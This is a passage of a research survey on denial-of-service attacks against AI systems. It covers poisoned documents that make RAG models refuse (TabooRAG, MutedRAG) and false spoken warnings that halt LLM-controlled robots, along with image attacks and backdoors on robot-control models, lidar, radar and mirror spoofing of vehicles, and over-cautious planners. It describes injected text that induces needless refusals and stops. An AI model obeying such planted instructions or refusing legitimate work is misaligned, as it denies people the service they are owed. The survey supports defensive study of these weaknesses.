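| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Ministral 3 8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 63.7% | 49.4% | 29.7% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
| MutedRAG | 74.8% | 8.7% | 19.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
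| WDoS | 40.8% | 38.4% | 37.6% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| TabooRAG | 61.6% | 69.6% | 81.2% | 76.3% | 73.1% |

MutedRAG has weakened most. On HotpotQA, it blocked 79.3 percent of GPT-4's answers in the original experiments but only 4.6 percent of GPT-5.2's. Model size doesn't explain the change, since the attack mostly fails against Ministral 3 8B, which is about as small as Llama 3 8B but more than a year newer. Newer models seem better at distinguishing the user's question from a request buried in a document. The jamming attack has weakened less, even though it had the advantage of tuning each document directly against the target.

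TabooRAG may also be becoming less effective. It blocked DeepSeek-V4-Pro less often than its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, whichever of the nine models the attacker used for tuning. The gap ranged from 3 to 21 percentage points. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that a developer can reduce this weakness without eliminating it.

### Defences against TabooRAG

Perplexity checks fail against TabooRAG because its documents read as naturally as genuine ones. Li, Wang and colleagues tested six other defences with GPT-5.2 as the target.

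| Defence | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Rephrase the question before searching | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Remove retrieved documents that seem to contain planted instructions | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Remove retrieved documents that seem irrelevant to the question | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Have a second model check whether the documents justify the refusal | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
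| Screen new documents for plausibility | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Screen new documents with a fake-news classifier | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

Rephrasing helped on MS-MARCO and the fake-news classifier helped on the other two collections, but no defence brought the attack's success rate below 43 percent on any of the three. The researchers set the two screening tools to accept about 95 percent of genuine passages, so each would also reject about one genuine passage in twenty.

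Checking the refusal with a second model barely helped, because that model read the same planted document and judged the refusal justified. Most of the other defences also assess a document by its own text or by how well it fits the question, and TabooRAG optimises for both. None of the six defences checks for independent evidence that the claimed restriction exists.

A template that put more emphasis on security had mixed effects on TabooRAG's success rate on Natural Questions. The rate rose from 61.6 to 81.0 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 64.4 to 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fell from 69.3 to 56.8 percent for Qwen3.5-35B, and hardly changed for GPT-5.2. Adding safety instructions to a template can therefore make some models much more vulnerable to the attack, and an operator would need to test a particular model to know the effect.

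## Simulated robots halted by false spoken alarms

Some robots transcribe nearby speech and pass the text to a language model, which decides what the robot does next. A bystander can stop such a robot by shouting a warning, but anyone can also stop it by playing a recorded warning. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Jonathan Steinberg and Oren Gal measured how often false warnings disrupt a simulated home robot and tested whether instructions in the model's prompt can prevent the disruption.

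### The simulated robot

At each decision, the model received a computer-generated image of a household scene, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, the conversation so far and a transcript of recent speech. It then chose one of about 25 actions, such as stopping, alerting a person or acknowledging a message. The experiment used four models that accept both images and text: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5 38B and Qwen3-VL 32B.

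Steinberg and Gal inserted short safety phrases into the transcript. Eight of the 15 were orders to stop, in English or Chinese, and seven reported hazards such as a gas leak or an overheating motor. All were in ordinary language, and none was tuned to a particular model. Averaged over models and prompts, a single order stopped the robot in 8 to 34 percent of trials, depending on the wording, and a single hazard report did so in 2 to 11 percent. Without an inserted phrase, undefended models stopped in fewer than 0.5 percent of trials.

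The rate also depended on how speech reached the model. When the operator's commands and background speech shared one transcript, the models stopped in 9.7 percent of trials on average. Labelling the operator as verified and the other speaker as unknown left the average at about 9 percent, although it cut InternVL's rate from 11.8 to 4.9 percent. When the operator typed commands and only background speech went into the transcript, the average fell to 3.2 percent. Steinberg and Gal later discuss this arrangement as though the false warning were typed too, but their set-up keeps it in the transcript. If the set-up is as they first described it, giving the operator a separate channel removed about two-thirds of the stops.

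Speaker labels could backfire if an attacker can forge them. Kawada and Kellis (2026) found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that a message's claimed source changes how much the message shifts a model's answer, even when nothing authenticates the claim.

### Stopping and stalling

Steinberg and Gal counted hard stops separately from the disruption success rate, a broader measure that also includes needless calls to a person and acknowledgements given instead of doing the work.

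They compared a baseline prompt, which treated speech as trustworthy, with six prompts that added a defensive rule. The table gives averages over the four models for the five most effective phrases.

| Rule in the prompt | Hard stops | Any disruption | Any disruption, Qwen only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 72.1% | 96% |
| Act only on the registered operator's voice | 57.8% | 69.5% | 100% |
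| Check spoken warnings against the camera | 30.6% | 49.7% | 86% |
| Be cautious and ask the operator instead of stopping | 24.2% | 53.0% | 100% |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22.0% | 42.3% | 100% |
| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 40.9% | 98% |
| Wait for three consistent warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% | 87% |

These rates are higher because they cover only the best phrases, picked after testing all 15. Across all the phrases, the undefended models stopped in 9.6 to 40.4 percent of trials. But an attacker could run the same tests, so the higher rates are a fair guide to what a prepared attacker might achieve.

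The voice rule did little because a model that reads a transcript cannot check the speaker's voice. The camera rule raised InternVL's hard stops from 45 to 71 percent. The three-warning rule had the lowest rate of hard stops, but this is weak evidence of protection because an attacker who knows the rule can easily play three warnings.

Under the distrust rule, Qwen was disrupted in 98 percent of trials, but it stopped completely in only 10 percent of trials. In the other 88 percent, it acknowledged the warning, often while stating that it would not act on it. Qwen also behaved like this without an attack. The paper reports that the false warnings increased disruption by 31.5 percentage points, which implies that Qwen was already disrupted in about two-thirds of trials. Elsewhere the paper gives lower baselines for the same model, so the exact increase is uncertain.

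The measure also counts a wasted turn the same as a complete halt. An acknowledgement replaces one useful action, so an attacker has to keep talking to delay the robot, whereas a stopped robot may wait until someone restarts it. An acknowledgement therefore probably gives the attacker much less leverage.

The attack kept working in four-turn conversations, in which the models could see their earlier responses. With the baseline prompt, hard stops ranged from 24.2 percent of attacked turns for GPT-5 Nano to 87.0 percent for Qwen. The distrust rule cut hard stops to between 0 and 16.5 percent, but the attack still disrupted the robot in 30.7 to 78.7 percent of attacked turns.

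### What the strictest rule gives up

A robot that ignores all speech also ignores people trying to prevent an accident. Under the distrust rule, every model responded to fewer than 7 percent of genuine hazards, and GPT-5 Nano responded to 0.6 percent. The attacker can no longer cause many stops, but warnings lose their value, as they do when a human operator stops heeding alarms.

The size of this loss is hard to judge because Steinberg and Gal give the 7 percent figure without a matching one for the baseline prompt. Spoken hazard reports seldom stopped the robot under any prompt, so some of its failure to respond may predate the rule.

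### Different alarms from the same speaker

Playing several different warnings worked better than repeating one. The table gives the rate of hard stops for the six most effective phrases. The last column gives the rate calculated for three phrases if each had an independent chance of stopping the robot, equal to the rate for one phrase.

| Model | One phrase | Same phrase three times | Three different phrases | Three separate chances |
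|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 80.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 64.6% | 59.4% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 38.3% | 29.2% | 79.2% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.0% | 43.3% | 90.0% | 97.3% |

Repeating a phrase raised the stopping rate only for Gemini and made Qwen much less likely to stop. According to the paper's summary, two different phrases were two to eight times as effective as one phrase repeated, but the ratio in the detailed results is 1.0 to 2.0.

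Steinberg and Gal attribute the pattern to corroboration. A single warning might be noise, but two different ones look like independent evidence of the same emergency. Safety engineers also give more weight to independent signals that agree. The models can't tell that both warnings came from one loudspeaker. The models' written explanations fit this account. When two different phrases led to a stop, 63.0 percent of the explanations mentioned more than one type of signal, compared with 46.1 percent when one phrase was repeated.

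The table alone doesn't show that the phrases corroborate each other, because the figures would be nearly the same if each phrase had a separate chance of stopping the robot. Trials that mixed the two types of phrase give better evidence. On its own, an order stopped the robot in 19.5 percent of trials and a hazard report in 5.2 percent. If those rates come from comparable trials, separate chances would give about 35 percent for two orders and 24 percent for an order with a hazard report. The observed rates were 28.0 and 31.3 percent. Agreement between different types of warning therefore seems to stop the robot more often than separate chances would, while a second order adds less than its own rate would suggest.

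Tests outside robotics show that models differ in this respect. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave models news reports containing false claims about invented people. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all the claims when three reports used different wording and 76 percent when the reports were identical. Llama 3.2 accepted more when the reports were identical, 71 percent compared with 34 percent. When the identical reports came with a note that they were reprints of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, but Llama 3.2 still accepted 74 percent.

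Newer models can follow a rule against double counting precisely. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, told models to count each source only once. In a test where reports from one source made independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the answer the rule prescribes in all 744 cases, while GPT-6 Luna did so in 165. Obeying the rule moved the first two models' estimates further from the correct probability, because it discarded real evidence. A robot with such a rule might likewise discount a person who reports smoke and then flames. It would also need to know which warnings came from the same source, and a plain transcript doesn't contain that information.

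### Alarms the camera cannot check

Steinberg and Gal argue that a false alarm works better if the camera can't disprove it. False reports of an overheating motor stopped the robot in 10.9 percent of trials, compared with 2.4 percent for reports of a spill on the floor. But a camera can't see a gas leak either, and that report stopped the robot in only 3.8 percent of trials, so the hard-stop evidence for the claim comes mostly from the motor phrase.

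The broader measure supports it better. With a shared transcript, the false report of a gas leak disrupted the robot in 59.0 percent of trials, the highest rate for any phrase, and the report of an overheating motor did in 52.1 percent. Reports of a spill, a trapped hand or a child in danger, which a camera could often check, caused disruption in 24 to 28 percent. These rates include disruption that would have happened anyway. Calling a person about a possible gas leak is also sensible, and less drastic than stopping, but it lets an attacker take up that person's time.

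### Is safety training the cause?

Refusal training can't fully explain why the robots stop too easily, at least with Qwen. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen3-VL with weights altered to remove the internal patterns associated with refusal. It stopped in 14.5 percent of trials, compared with 13.8 percent for the original. The models may have learned to connect warnings with stopping from ordinary text, or from general training to follow instructions.

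The altered model was also disrupted in 65 to 95 percent of trials with no false warning, depending on the prompt, so removing safety training isn't a usable defence.

Stopping for a shouted warning differs from declining a harmful request, so it shouldn't be surprising that a model can do one without the other. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) similarly reports that refusals models learn in text don't always carry over when they control a robot. Text-based refusal attacks such as TabooRAG may depend more on refusal training, but no comparable test has settled that.

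### Defences outside the prompt

The experiment tested only rules written into the prompt, and it inserted the warnings directly as text. It used no microphone, speech recognition or physical robot, and background noise might make a real attack harder. The paper suggests, without testing either idea, that an attacker could use a $5 loudspeaker or affect a whole fleet by compromising a cloud speech service. It also acknowledges that someone close enough to hide a loudspeaker could unplug the robot or block its path.

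Steinberg and Gal recommend checking who is speaking before any text reaches the model. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) built a related defence in which the operator cryptographically signs a mission listing the permitted actions, objects and places. A separate program rejects any proposed action outside the mission, and background speech can't change what the mission permits. In 240 trials with two language models, injected messages led the model to propose an unauthorised action 109 times, and the program rejected every one.

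Those rejections stop an attacker from redirecting the robot, but if the model keeps proposing forbidden actions, the program keeps rejecting them and the robot makes no progress. Chepuri and Srivastava list repeated false warnings as a possible attack but didn't test them. They also suggest authorising a few emergency actions in advance, including stopping. A false warning could still trigger that stop unless the robot also required evidence from a trusted sensor.

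### Freezing a robot with an altered image

An attacker can also immobilise a robot without a false alarm. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. These models can output a code that ends a sequence of movements or means "do nothing". The attack alters the camera image so that the model produces this code whatever the user's instruction.

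The attacker doesn't know the user's instruction, so the method starts with 20 possible ones. It replaces words with synonyms to find versions that make the robot less likely to freeze, then adjusts the image until the robot freezes with those too, and repeats both steps. No colour value changes by more than 4 on the 0-to-255 scale.

On four sets of simulated manipulation tasks, the attack success rate averaged 95.4 percent for OpenVLA, 73.3 percent for SpatialVLA and 59.8 percent for π0, or 76.2 percent overall. Images tuned to only one instruction succeeded 17.0, 20.1 and 2.5 percent of the time, respectively. Random noise of the same size never froze SpatialVLA or π0 and froze OpenVLA 8.3 percent of the time. The researchers varied the size of the change only for SpatialVLA, where a limit of 1 step almost never worked and a limit of 8 steps worked more than 95 percent of the time.

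This attack is much more demanding than playing a recording, because the attacker needs a full copy of the model and control of the camera image. It doesn't exploit caution, because the model freezes without having judged that moving would be unsafe. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) groups both attacks as "denial of action", separate from attacks that make a model run slowly.

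Freezing a robot seems to be easier than taking control of it. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on robot-control models in simulation and on real robots, and found that existing methods mostly caused undirected failures or left the robot motionless. Attackers with access to the training data can also poison it. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), a small number of poisoned training examples taught a robot arm to move to a fixed position whenever a trigger word appeared in its instructions. The arm otherwise worked normally.

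Checking who gave a warning would not help against attacks like these, because they don't use one. Wang and colleagues add that a frozen robot can look as though it has finished its task or is on standby, so nearby staff may take some time to notice. The camera also stays still while the robot is frozen, so the same altered image can keep working.

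## Bench and road tests of phantom objects and sensor spoofing

The attacker in the FreezeVLA experiments needed control of the robot's camera feed. A vehicle's sensors are easier to reach because they take in whatever light and radio waves arrive from the road. Researchers have used projectors, lasers, mirrors and radio transmitters to make vehicles detect, and sometimes brake for, objects that aren't there.

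### How each sensor reports an obstacle

An object detector is software that searches camera images for patterns like those in its training pictures, such as people, cars and road signs. A single image contains no direct measurement of distance, and a flat picture of a person has the outline and colours of a person, so the detector may report a pedestrian.

Lidar sends out short pulses of infrared laser light and times their echoes. An object whose echo returns after a time Δ*t* is at a distance of *c*Δ*t*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so a delay of 200 nanoseconds means 30 metres. The sensor does this in thousands of directions, often ten times a second, and produces a cloud of points. To create a false point 10 metres away, an attacker's pulse must arrive 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires in that direction, and a timing error of 7 nanoseconds moves the point by about a metre. An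 attacker who only records the lidar's pulses and sends them back can't place a point closer than the attacking device, because that requires predicting when the lidar will fire.

Most car radars transmit a signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has gone up, and the gap between the two frequencies gives the distance. If the frequency rises by 30 megahertz per microsecond, an object 50 metres away produces a gap of 10 megahertz. The radar calculates speed from small changes between successive echoes. A transmitter that imitates the signal with the right rate of rise and delay therefore makes the radar detect an object that isn't there. A signal with different settings mostly adds noise and shortens the radar's range, according to *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026).

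### From a false detection to the brakes

A false detection must pass through several stages of software before the car brakes. Fusion combines data from different sensors. Tracking links detections from one frame to the next and estimates how the object is moving. Planning then brakes if it predicts that the object will be in the car's path. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, a lidar phantom can get through these stages only if lidar outweighs the other sensors in fusion and the phantom is close to the car and persists for some time while the car moves.

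Tracking is the main reason a single false frame often has no effect. Suppose a tracker ignores an object until it has appeared in three consecutive frames. If random glitches affect one frame in a thousand independently, the chance that any given three consecutive frames are all affected is about one in a billion. The rule is much less effective against an attacker who keeps trying. At ten frames a second, a phantom that appears in only half the frames has a 79 percent chance of appearing in three consecutive frames within two seconds. Requiring more frames would also delay the response to real obstacles, since a car at 60 kilometres an hour already travels 5 metres in three frames.

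Sensor fusion involves a similar compromise. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 percent of real obstacles, independently. A car that brakes when either reports something misses 1 in 10,000, while a car that waits for both misses about 1 in 50. Designers who worry about collisions have a strong reason to let either sensor trigger the brakes, but an attacker then has to deceive only one.

### Projected pedestrians and road signs

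Early tests of projected images targeted a device that only warns the driver. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) used a portable projector on a drone to show false traffic signs to a Mobileye driver-assistance unit, which identified them as real signs.

Researchers at the same university, Ben-Gurion in Israel, then tested a car that could brake on its own. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Paganini, 2020) reprints their account. The researchers projected a picture of a person onto a closed road in front of a Tesla Model X, which slowed from 18 to 14 miles per hour (about 29 to 23 km/h). The car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should detect nothing where there is only light on the road. Judging from how the car behaved, the researchers think Tesla had adopted a "better safe than sorry" policy of acting on the camera alone.

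To find out how briefly a phantom could appear and still be detected, researchers played videos of a stop sign on a screen two metres in front of the car. The sign lasted between one frame (about 41 milliseconds) and a full second, and the Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. This would make sense if the software had to detect a sign in several frames before reporting it. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* reports that an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye unit.

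Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, hid a stop sign for half a second in a McDonald's advertisement and played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road. A Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the road. The television stood in for a hacked digital billboard, which the researchers didn't test. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attack without electronics, using a traffic sign concealed in a printed advertisement like those on the sides of buses. The Mobileye unit ignored colour and context, so it read the concealed sign as real.

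Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* puts the cost of a drone and projector at a few hundred dollars. The projected images have to be visible, so the road projections worked at night. The published results are demonstrations on particular cars and do not include a measured rate of braking.

The manufacturers did not accept that this was a security flaw. According to the researchers, quoted by Threatpost, Mobileye replied that its system "saw an image of a street sign, and this is good enough". Tesla declined to comment on the 2020 findings because some of the tests used an experimental stop-sign feature. The researchers answered that the feature had nothing to do with the braking for the projected person. Tesla later told them that Autopilot was for attentive drivers who were ready to take over. That is a reasonable answer for a car with a driver, but it would not apply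 to a driverless taxi, which has no driver to take over.

Charlie Miller, who led vehicle security at the driverless-car company Cruise, told WIRED that the attacks would not work on most truly autonomous cars, because lidar measures distance and doesn't detect pictures on a billboard. Ben Nassi replied that a car will have some accidents if it ignores whatever its other sensors can't confirm: "Mitigating phantoms comes with a price." Miller said lidar-equipped cars had solved this problem. The Ben-Gurion team didn't test any such car, so their results can't settle the disagreement. They built a detector that recognises phantoms from the camera image alone.

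### False walls made with lasers

In 2019, Cao, Xiao and colleagues studied how to spoof a car's lidar so that Baidu's Apollo driving software would detect a false obstacle just in front of the car. Firing a laser at the lidar wasn't enough, because the object detector didn't recognise the resulting points as an obstacle. Choosing the pattern of false points by optimisation raised the success rate to about 75 percent.

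They then simulated the car's response. In one scenario, the car braked from 43 kilometres an hour to a standstill within a second, which is harder than most real cars can brake. In another, the phantom kept the car stopped at a red light after the light changed. The second scenario is closer to denial of service and seems easier to carry out, because the attacker can aim at a stationary car.

Aiming was the main limitation of the laboratory tests that followed. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, reviewed eight earlier physical experiments. Most used a stationary lidar, none worked from further than 15 metres, and the fastest approaching target moved at 5 kilometres an hour.

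Lidars also improved, but not enough to remove the weaknesses. In 2024, Takami Sato and others tested nine commercial models, and Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* reports that both early and later generations were vulnerable. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, so an attacker can't predict when to fire to create a coherent false object. Some also send pulses in pairs with a varying interval and reject echoes that don't match it. Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, and protection against attackers was a side benefit.

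The 2025 study by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues dealt with the difficulty of aiming lasers at a distant lidar. At 110 metres, an error of a tenth of a degree would move the beam 19 centimetres, and the beam is only about 10 centimetres across. Their system finds the lidar with an infrared camera, which detects the sensor's own laser light from more than 100 metres away, and a motor keeps the attacking lasers pointed at it. The attacker stands beside a straight, flat road and must know the lidar's height.

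The researchers used this system to put a false wall in front of a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour. The car carried a Velodyne VLP-32c, an older lidar that scans in a fixed pattern. The table gives the average number of false points at different distances from the wall.

| Distance from the car to the false wall | False points |
|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 248 |
| 40–50 m | 623 |
| 30–40 m | 897 |
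| 20–30 m | 1,016 |
| 10–20 m | 676 |
| 0–10 m | 410 |

The wall was therefore densest just before the car came within 20 metres, the distance it needs to brake from that speed. Sato and colleagues conclude that hard braking would be inevitable. But a person was driving, so this run measured only the sensor's output, not a braking decision. The study's often-quoted success rate of at least 96 percent is for hiding a real pedestrian, the opposite attack.

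A separate test used a small vehicle driving itself with Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. The vehicle approached at 15 kilometres an hour, stopped in front of the false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. This is the clearest laboratory example of laser light immobilising a cautious vehicle, but the speed was low and newer lidar designs have improved on the one used.

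Random timing should prevent a false wall like this one, but it doesn't stop an attacker from blinding the lidar. Sato and colleagues fired very rapid pulses at two newer lidars and erased at least 96 percent of the points in a window 20 degrees wide. They recommend that cars detect this kind of jamming and respond, perhaps by slowing down. This is sensible, since a blinded car might otherwise hit someone, but it lets an attacker who can't create a false obstacle trigger a fallback by jamming the lidar instead.

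Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomLiDAR*, reached a similar result without lasers by aiming electromagnetic interference at the lidar's internal electronics. They could add points, remove them or switch the sensor off. They tested five commercial lidars, mainly as components. If a car stops when it loses its lidar, an attacker who only wants to stop it may find switching off the sensor more useful than faking a convincing object.

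### Mirrors

A mirror can create a phantom obstacle from the lidar's own light. The pulse bounces off the mirror, hits something else and returns by the same route, but the lidar's software calculates the position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. If the mirror is 5 metres away and the reflected object is 3 metres from the mirror, the lidar reports an obstacle 8 metres away, behind the mirror. Random timing and paired pulses should not help, because the echo comes from the lidar's own pulse.

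Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested this on a Kia Soul with a modern Ouster lidar and Autoware, using up to six mirror tiles. Each tile was 30 centimetres square, and the set cost about $60. With two tiles, the software reported an unknown object with low confidence but still treated it as an obstacle. With four tiles, it reported a car with 65 percent confidence, which rose to 74 percent with six.

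They then let the car drive itself towards the six tiles at 8 kilometres an hour. The angle of the mirrors determined when the phantom appeared. At 30 degrees, it appeared when the car was within a few metres, and the car braked abruptly. At 60 degrees, the car stopped well before the turn. Yahia and colleagues describe a full stop in "every successful attack", which leaves open how many attempts failed.

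The mirrors need no power or aiming, and the attacker can leave before the car arrives. But the attacker must guess the car's route and find a suitable surface for the light to bounce off. The phantom also appears only within a certain range of distances, so a mirror that stops one car may not affect another whose lidar is mounted elsewhere.

In a traffic simulation by Yahia and colleagues, the car braked from 25 kilometres an hour to zero in about a second, and the vehicle behind ran into it in all three mirror arrangements they listed. As few as 25 false points triggered the braking. The collisions depend on how the simulated follower drives, so they don't provide a crash rate for real roads.

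### False radar targets

To fool a radar, an attacker has to fake both distance and speed, because an object that seems to get closer while its measured speed is zero would be easy to reject. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, faked both at once with a single transmitter, so that the phantom moved as a real vehicle could. Their proof of concept used a software-defined radio, a general-purpose radio controlled by a computer. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) extended such attacks to commercial car radars, using signals sent over the air to create several moving phantoms at chosen angles.

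The attacker also needs the radar's settings. *Who is in Control?* (2020) assumed that attackers at the roadside already knew which type of radar the car used. According to the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), MadRadar, a system from 2024, avoids this requirement by estimating an unknown radar's settings in real time. It then adds, removes or moves objects in the radar's output. The survey also covers mmSpoof, which works from more than 100 metres away.

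The experiments with MadRadar and the two systems from 2021 and 2022 tested whether a phantom appeared in the radar's output. They didn't show that a car would brake for it. If the car's sensor fusion gives more weight to camera or lidar than to radar, a false radar target might have no effect.

An attacker can try to get past sensor fusion by making a real object appear nearer or further away than it is. *Researchers successfully fool vehicle lidar systems* (Butcher, 2022) describes a Duke University attack that does this. The camera also detects the object, so comparing camera and lidar data doesn't expose the false distance. Sato and colleagues list the physical test of this attack as reaching 5 metres, with no moving target.

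### How far the results carry over to driverless taxis

The table lists the tests in which software controlled a vehicle's brakes.

| False object | Vehicle | Speed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected pedestrian | Tesla Model X | 29 km/h | Slowed to 23 km/h |
| Stop sign in a video advertisement | Tesla Model X, with newer hardware | Not given | Stopped |
| Wall made with lasers | Small test vehicle running Autoware | 15 km/h | Stopped until the attack ended |
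| Car made with mirrors | Kia Soul running Autoware | 8 km/h | Stopped |

None of these vehicles is a commercial driverless taxi. The Teslas had no lidar, and the two Autoware vehicles ran open-source software in setups that braked for lidar detections. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that private fleets such as Waymo's may have their own countermeasures. Before publishing, they warned companies that make highly automated vehicles with lidar, but their paper includes no replies. The tests show that a false object can make some systems brake, but they give very little idea of how often this would happen in a robotaxi.

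Test speeds are also low, mostly for safety. This matters a lot when judging crash risk, since a car doing 8 kilometres an hour can stop almost at once. It matters less for denial of service, because an attacker who wants to block a street can wait for a car to slow down or stop at a junction. Attackers may have little reason to use lasers anyway, since a real object that the car detects correctly, such as a traffic cone, can also stop it. Spoofing's main advantages are that it can work from a distance and may leave no evidence.

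Lidar spoofing can also make a vehicle miscalculate its own position without creating a phantom obstacle. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) did this by injecting false lidar points, and the attack worked in detailed surroundings such as city streets, where older methods often failed. They also found that the vehicle's motion sensors could expose the false position, but they focused on correcting the error, not on whether the vehicle would stop.

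### Phantom braking without an attacker

Cars also brake for nothing when nobody is attacking them, which drivers call phantom braking. The best record comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, which investigated 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the case in June 2026, lists 1,182 complaints to NHTSA and 25,731 reports from Tesla. Without duplicates, the total is 25,900, or about 37 per 1,000 cars. The document also lists 3,547 unique vehicle numbers. If this figure covers all the reports, they came from about one car in 200, with an average of seven reports per car.

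Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in their lane. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Most overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and NHTSA found no collisions. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said it had not ruled out a defect. The lack of crashes is somewhat reassuring about sudden slowing, but those cars never came to a complete stop and had a driver who could override the software.

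NHTSA noted that some of the data matched the timing of Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The projected pedestrian had slowed a Tesla that still had radar, so combining the two sensors had not made the cars immune.

Complaints are a poor measure of how often phantom braking happens. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) points out that NHTSA doesn't verify them, and the regulator found that they rose around recalls and news coverage. They also don't include distance driven, so they can't be converted into a rate per mile. But they show how easily a deliberate attack could have gone unnoticed. In the first 47 days of 2022, complaints to NHTSA grew from 99 to 314, an increase of about 32 a week. If an attacker had caused 20 false brakings a week and one driver in ten had complained, that would have added only two complaints a week.

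In 2025, after Tesla had updated its software, NHTSA recorded only 19 incidents. The same attack would have added about 104 that year, raising the total more than sixfold. Reducing accidental false fallbacks therefore also improves security, because it makes deliberate ones easier to spot.

The location of incidents is of limited help in telling attacks from accidents, because accidental causes also sit in fixed places. According to WardsAuto's *Countering the phantom braking phenomenon*, low streetlights and manhole covers can set off the brakes. About a third of the slowdowns in complaints the Inquirer described happened on two-lane roads, for example when a truck was coming the other way. *bAdvertisement* shows a Tesla reading a Burger King sign as a stop sign, so even a phantom sign in an advertisement can be an accident. A group of incidents at one bend might be caused by an attacker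 with a mirror or by a shadow.

*Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar* (2026) describes how radar signals from nearby cars can resemble real echoes and produce false targets, especially in dense traffic. A deliberate radar phantom uses the same mechanism, so an investigator would need the raw signal, and preferably recordings from other cars, to have much chance of telling interference from an attack. A driver's complaint or a log that records only the detected object and the braking would not be enough.

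Accidental false stops can also shut down a service. WardsAuto reports that EasyMile, which runs autonomous shuttles, had to suspend operations because of phantom braking. An attacker who caused enough unexplained stops might lead a regulator to suspend a service, without having to stop every vehicle.

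## Simulation tests of over-cautious driving software

A driverless car can stop needlessly even when it detects its surroundings correctly. The planner, the part of the software that decides how the car responds, can be so cautious that it stops for a harmless object. An attacker could then trigger a stop with something like a cardboard box, without needing a laser or projector.

Planning usually has three stages. Route planning chooses the roads, and behavioural planning chooses an action, such as keeping to the lane, changing lanes or stopping. Local planning turns that action into an exact path and speed. Most research on needless stops concerns the behavioural stage. In the main open-source driving systems, this stage consists of hand-written rules, such as treating a lane as blocked if the free space is narrower than the car.

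### Freezing without an adversary

An ordinary crowd can make a cautious robot stop, even though a safe path usually exists. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this as the "freezing robot" problem, in which the planner rates every way forward as unsafe once its surroundings become complex enough.

Suppose two people walk towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide. One is a metre from the left wall and the other a metre from the right, which leaves 1.5 metres between them. The robot can't predict their exact paths, so for every second it looks ahead, it adds half a metre to each side of the space each person might occupy. Two seconds ahead, those spaces cover the whole corridor, so a robot that must avoid all of them has no path through.

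*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even when it knows exactly where each person would walk in its absence. People walking shoulder to shoulder may fill a corridor, and a planner that treats their paths as fixed will find no gap. In practice, people make room for each other, so the planner also has to predict how they will respond to the robot.

Trautman tested robot navigation in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at Caltech. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, a planner that modelled cooperation did about as well as a person steering the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. One robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way, so the result can be a collision rather than a harmless standstill.

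Newer robots still freeze. According to the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), planners trained by trial and error often freeze in crowds, and one remedy is to predict where the robot would get stuck and avoid going there. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) describes a driving planner that considers many possible manoeuvres and predicts how other road users would respond to each.

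These remedies work less well against an adversary. A planner that expects people to make room can get past an ordinary crowd, but somebody who wants to block the robot can refuse to move, leaving it to wait or risk hitting them. Planning for the worst case doesn't rely on people cooperating, but *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists it as a known cause of freezing in dense crowds.

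### How PlanFuzz searches for needless stops

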